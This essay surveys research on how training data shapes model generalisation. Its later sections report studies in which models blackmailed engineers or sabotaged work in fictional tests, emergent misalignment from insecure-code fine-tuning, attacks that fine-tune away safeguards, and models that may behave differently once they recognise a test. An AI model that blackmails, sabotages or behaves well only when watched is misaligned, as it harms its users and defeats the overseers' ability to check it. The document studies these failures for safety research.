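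| Landbird on land | 3,498 | right | 0.34 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | wrong | 6.5 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | wrong | 21.4 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | right | 1.1 |

A bird classifier that uses only the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. It scores 50% on a test set with equal numbers from each group, and zero on two of the groups. A large network can memorise the other 240 training images individually and use the background for the rest.

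Group balancing removes the advantage of the shortcut. One way is to subsample, which here means keeping 56 images from each group and discarding the other 4,571. The other way is to keep everything and give each image the weight

w = N/(4n)

where N is the total number of images and n is the number in that image's group. Each waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. With either method, the background gives the right answer for only half of the training data, which is no better than guessing. Balancing the two classes alone would not achieve this. About 95% of landbirds are on land and 95% of waterbirds are on water, so the background would still be right 95% of the time.

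*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these methods with more elaborate ones on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity is blond, and few of the blond examples are men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify how two sentences are related, and words such as "never" are a shortcut to the answer "contradiction". In CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

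| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweight classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Reweight groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsample groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO, much like DoReMi, continually shifts weight during training towards the groups where the model does worst. It averages 1.7 points higher than subsampling, but this lead comes from MultiNLI. It also took 39 minutes for one pass over the data, compared with 5 for subsampling.

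Surprisingly, training on 224 images of birds can work better than training on 4,795. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, so they probably needed few examples to tell the birds apart. Idrissi and colleagues also use a toy example to show why reweighting can be less reliable than subsampling. A network with enough parameters can memorise the rare images from irrelevant details, after which the large weights on those images have little effect. Reweighting therefore worked in the toy example only when training stopped early, whereas subsampling made the shortcut useless from the start. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result for a linear classifier and data in which extreme values are fairly common.

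Ordinary training did much better on Waterbirds than a background-only classifier would, partly because Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. This requires someone to label the background of each validation image. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Balancing can only address shortcuts that someone has already identified, and average accuracy can hide the others.

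### When a second hospital makes things worse

Adding training data from the place where a model will be used can lower its accuracy on the group it handles worst. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested this with chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. For each of nine labels, they trained a model on one hospital's images, then another on those images plus a second hospital's. They measured accuracy separately on ill and healthy patients from both hospitals and kept the lowest of the four figures. In 47 of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital's images lowered this worst-group accuracy, even though half of the test groups came from that hospital.

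Adding data from another hospital can create a shortcut because the proportion of patients who are ill differs between hospitals. In the CheXpert dataset, 70% of 192,000 images show at least one of seven conditions, compared with 23% of 100,000 in PadChest. A classifier that calls every CheXpert patient ill and every PadChest patient healthy is right on 73% of the combined images, while one that gives every patient the same answer is right on at most 54%. Knowing the hospital doesn't help the classifier separate ill patients from healthy ones within either hospital.

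Networks can easily learn to recognise the hospital, since scanners and procedures leave traces in the images. Compton and colleagues found that networks trained only to detect disease often learned representations that perfectly separated images from hospitals absent from their training data. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, the model improved on patients whose diagnosis could be guessed correctly from their hospital and got worse on the rest, as would be expected if it were using the hospital as a shortcut.

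Some of the harm may have a simpler cause than shortcuts. Adding a hospital with few ill patients could make a model diagnose the disease less often everywhere, and so miss more ill patients. Compton and colleagues did find that harm was more common when the added hospital had a lower rate of disease.

Extra data almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but often hurt with pneumonia, which is harder to see. When the researchers reduced the combined dataset to the size of the original one, 51% of comparisons showed a decline, so some of the benefit of adding a second hospital had come from having more images. Balancing the disease rates often helped, but the balanced model was sometimes worse than models trained on unbalanced data from one or both hospitals. A team adding a source should therefore compare label frequencies across sources before training and check each group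 separately afterwards.

### Steering a language model towards the general rule

A prompt can also fit two rules. Suppose a language model reads the worked sums 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, followed by the question 68 − 60. It could continue the sequence of answers and give 4, or do the subtraction and give 8. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this "answer+1" test and others like it on checkpoints of the OLMo 3 models in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion, even though its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining.

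Wen and colleagues tested several explanations for these swings. A single training step barely changed the model's answers, even with a high learning rate, so the latest batch of text alone did not cause the swings. Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. They propose that general and superficial solutions compete for the model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of pretraining may determine which prevails.

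They then tried to control the model's behaviour by choosing its training data. They continued training an intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model on each of three subsets of its pretraining data. The first was random, the second contained data that had moved the model towards continuing the pattern in the original run, and the third contained data that had moved it towards doing the sum. The model kept swinging between the two behaviours when trained on the random subset, but each chosen subset held it to the intended behaviour.

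This would be an unusually direct way to influence generalisation, but Wen and colleagues call the experiment small-scale and preliminary. They selected the data by its effect on "answer+1" and measured the result on the same test, so it might not apply to other tests. They also reversed the labels on film reviews to see whether models would follow the new labelling. Across checkpoints, scores on two review collections had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on reviews had almost no correlation with scores on news-style topics. They also don't identify what the chosen texts have in common. This is puzzling because OLMo 3 trained on randomly shuffled data, so any two long stretches should have had nearly the same composition. Until somebody finds what distinguishes the chosen texts, a team would need to finish one training run before it could choose data for the next.

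There is somewhat better evidence that the tests themselves are useful. Wen and colleagues used them to pick a checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training, the earlier checkpoint also resisted 53% of attempts to make it continue a harmful answer an attacker had begun, compared with 21% for the later one.

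### Insecure code and wider misconduct

In emergent misalignment, training on a small dataset changes a model's behaviour far outside the dataset's subject, so that the model acts against what its developers and users intend. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security vulnerabilities without telling the user, such as code that copies a file and then lets every user of the computer modify it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this narrow training led to misaligned behaviour on tasks unrelated to code. In a typical test question, a user said she had had enough of her husband and asked what to do.

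The insecure-code examples fit both a narrow rule, such as writing careless file permissions, and a broad one, such as harming the person who asks. Betley and colleagues tested the role of context with a control dataset in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This made supplying insecure code a reasonable response, and the broad misalignment did not appear. A filter that checked only the code would have treated the two datasets alike.

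Developers have turned this into a training method called inoculation prompting. If some training examples contain bad behaviour that is hard to remove, the developer keeps the responses unchanged but adds an instruction that asks for that behaviour. The instruction then explains the behaviour, which is meant to make the model less likely to adopt it when nobody asks.

The effect also depends on the model before fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive OLMo 3 checkpoints on the same insecure code, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules,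 but none reliably improved behaviour at the same training loss. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes that the fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. This may be part of the mechanism, but it would not by itself explain the effect in OLMo 3 checkpoints, which came from general pretraining and had no safety training to erode.

The subject of a fine-tuning dataset is therefore a poor guide to how broadly it will change a model's behaviour. A team should test how a coding dataset affects general conduct as well as code, and should run those tests on the checkpoint it plans to use.

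### Leaving hazardous knowledge out

Removing facts from pretraining is more predictable, because a model cannot recall a detailed fact it never encountered. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They were concerned about models with publicly downloadable weights, because users can fine-tune away any safety training.

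O'Brien and colleagues first used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 relevant scientific documents. A program then searched the training corpus for documents containing at least two of these terms. The search took little compute, and more than 90% of documents had too few terms to be flagged and were kept. In the two-stage version, a classifier read the flagged documents and removed only those it judged hazardous. This took less than 1% of the compute used for training. A stricter version removed all the flagged documents, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The researchers replaced the documents they removed and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

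They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance when the alternatives were hidden. The same models showed no apparent loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

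The filtered models also resisted later training. After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant biology text, the models still scored well below the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even under harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which did not change the filtered models' scores.

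This resistance has limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined group could run a longer one with more text. It could also give the model the missing facts, since the filtered models did well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced their ability to use such text, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore regain much of what the filter removed, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with such a tool could find the information without the model. A company that keeps its weights private could also make use of this by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

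An attempt to strengthen the effect by adding documents with false biological claims failed. The documents sometimes even raised test scores, perhaps by making the model more familiar with the vocabulary and helping it guess. Leaving out a body of knowledge was easier than replacing it with a coherent set of false claims.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Filtering is less effective at preventing bad behaviour, because a model can work out how to behave badly from many kinds of text. Pretraining data includes novels about murderous computers and technical papers about AI systems that deceive their developers. A model trained to play an AI assistant might draw on these to predict how the assistant would behave.

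In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. For the filtered model, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligences, about 9% of the pretraining corpus. For two others, they added generated stories, news articles and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. The AI acts well in the documents added for one model and badly in those added for the other.

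In the test, each model chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios about topics such as deception and avoiding shutdown. The added documents described scenarios similar to those in some of the questions, but not to those in the rest, which came from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any instruction tuning.

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
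|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it, and Tice and colleagues think a model learns more from these than from documents that never mention the choice.

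Random guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model had little overall preference on the matched questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning which kind of answer to choose on such questions. The textbook questions are a fairer test, but they have the same two-option format, and the same language model wrote both sets.

The benefit persisted after ordinary instruction tuning and training on preferences between pairs of answers. With a prompt that asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model pretrained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The documents also helped when they were added only in the final 1% of base training. After instruction tuning and preference training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen the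 documents from the start. Models with the added documents scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven ability tests, though some of that loss could be due to chance because each model was trained only once.

The documents gave no protection against emergent misalignment. It was also odd that, after instruction tuning, the model trained on text about misaligned AI behaved better than the ordinary model. Training on many examples of bad conduct might make it easier for a model to learn what later training is meant to discourage.

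OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents in a setting closer to a commercial one. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and the final training of an assistant. The researchers midtrained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of either the aligned or the misaligned documents. They then trained it on mathematics, code and reasoning using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

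The two models still differed in the expected direction on Tice's questions, but by less. They behaved alike on most tests of ordinary chat, and both did at least as well as a model trained on neither set. On tests in which a model acts as an agent using software tools, all three did about equally well on average. The researchers suggest that the documents may mainly have made alignment more prominent to the model, however the AI in them behaved. The chat results fit that explanation better than the idea that a model simply imitates the characters in its training documents.

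### Teaching the reasons for an action

Anthropic reported better results with different data in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how the company responded when its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged work in fictional tests. They attribute this behaviour mainly to safety training that consisted mostly of chat, which left the models to fall back on expectations from pretraining when they had to act with tools. In one test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

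Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests, keeping only responses in which it behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to work within established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The new responses explained the ethical reasons for a choice more often. In another dataset, a user described a difficult situation and the assistant gave careful advice, without facing a dilemma itself.

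| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour in tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra data | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with reasons for the choice | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset is the most useful of these for out-of-distribution generalisation. It was the least like the tests, required 1/28 as many tokens as the larger set of scenarios, and gave the best overall result on a broader audit of conduct. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Without this rewrite, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

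Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. This need not contradict OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning used tasks aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI deliberately left safety training out. Anthropic's documents also explained principles at length, while OpenAI's described an AI's choice in particular scenarios. Testing each kind of document with each kind of reinforcement learning would show which difference matters.

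Variety in the training data helped even when it seemed irrelevant. Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat exercises made the model's behaviour in the tests improve faster, although the model had no use for the tools. OpenAI has likewise reported gains from training on varied, realistic situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose scenarios that called for beneficial traits and found improvements across dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered.

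When training data fits more than one value, documents that explain the data can determine which value the model carries over to new situations. In a small experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

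The same method worked on tests of misconduct by AI agents. Training on documents that explain how a model should think about its own replacement, then fine-tuning on short conversations, reduced misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning without the documents lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, however, fine-tuning without the documents worked as well on the second model, so the documents may matter most when good examples are scarce.

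### How a few contrary examples change the outcome

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how easily later data can undo this effect. They invented a trading world in which an AI assigns crews to voyages, either by following a charter that shares work fairly among qualified crews or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model first on 190 million tokens of documents about AIs that follow the charter, and then on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

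When the two rules conflicted in the test, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. But replacing 164 of the assignments (2%) with examples that favoured profit over the charter reduced the charter model's rate to 13%. The reverse change reduced the profit model's rate to 46%.

The other 98% of assignments fit both rules, so only those 164 examples provided evidence about which one to follow. Similarly, the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds are the only evidence against the shortcut in Waterbirds. This is still a practical problem, because a real fine-tuning set will almost certainly contain some examples that reward the wrong motive. Searching for such examples may be a better use of time than adding more documents about good motives.

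The documents also only partly replaced examples. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the other two appeared only in the documents. The documents raised correct use of those two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains shrank when the documents described these clauses without showing them in use. In a test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on half of the language's rules made models worse at following the other half.

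Reinforcement learning weakened the effect too. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the documents increased charter choices by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Most of these experiments used a single run per condition. Baines and colleagues also copied public methods, and they expect AI companies to have better ones. Even so, their results are a good reason to repeat conduct tests after every later stage of training.

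### Conduct in tests and conduct in use

A model can do better on a test without behaving better in use, and the choice of training data can widen this gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it can remove the misbehaviour seen in the test without fixing the wider problem. It also leaves the test unable to detect that problem.

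Asking a model about its values is an even weaker test. In the trading experiment, the model trained on the 164 contrary examples recalled and endorsed the charter about as well as the model that still followed it. The difference appeared only in assignments that forced a choice between fairness and price. Baines and colleagues also varied how much more the fair choice cost. As it became more expensive, the model trained on the contrary examples followed the charter less and less, while the other model kept following it. Varying the disadvantage of good conduct in this way could help a team find the point at which a model stops behaving well.

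A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Documents about AI safety often describe tests like the ones researchers use, so training on these documents could make a model better at spotting a test without changing what it does elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers mention this possibility but did not control for it. In one test that comes closer to ordinary use, they took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, selected those in which models tended to deceive, and had the model write the next reply. This test covers only situations users have already brought to a chatbot, which leaves out most of what a new kind of agent might do.
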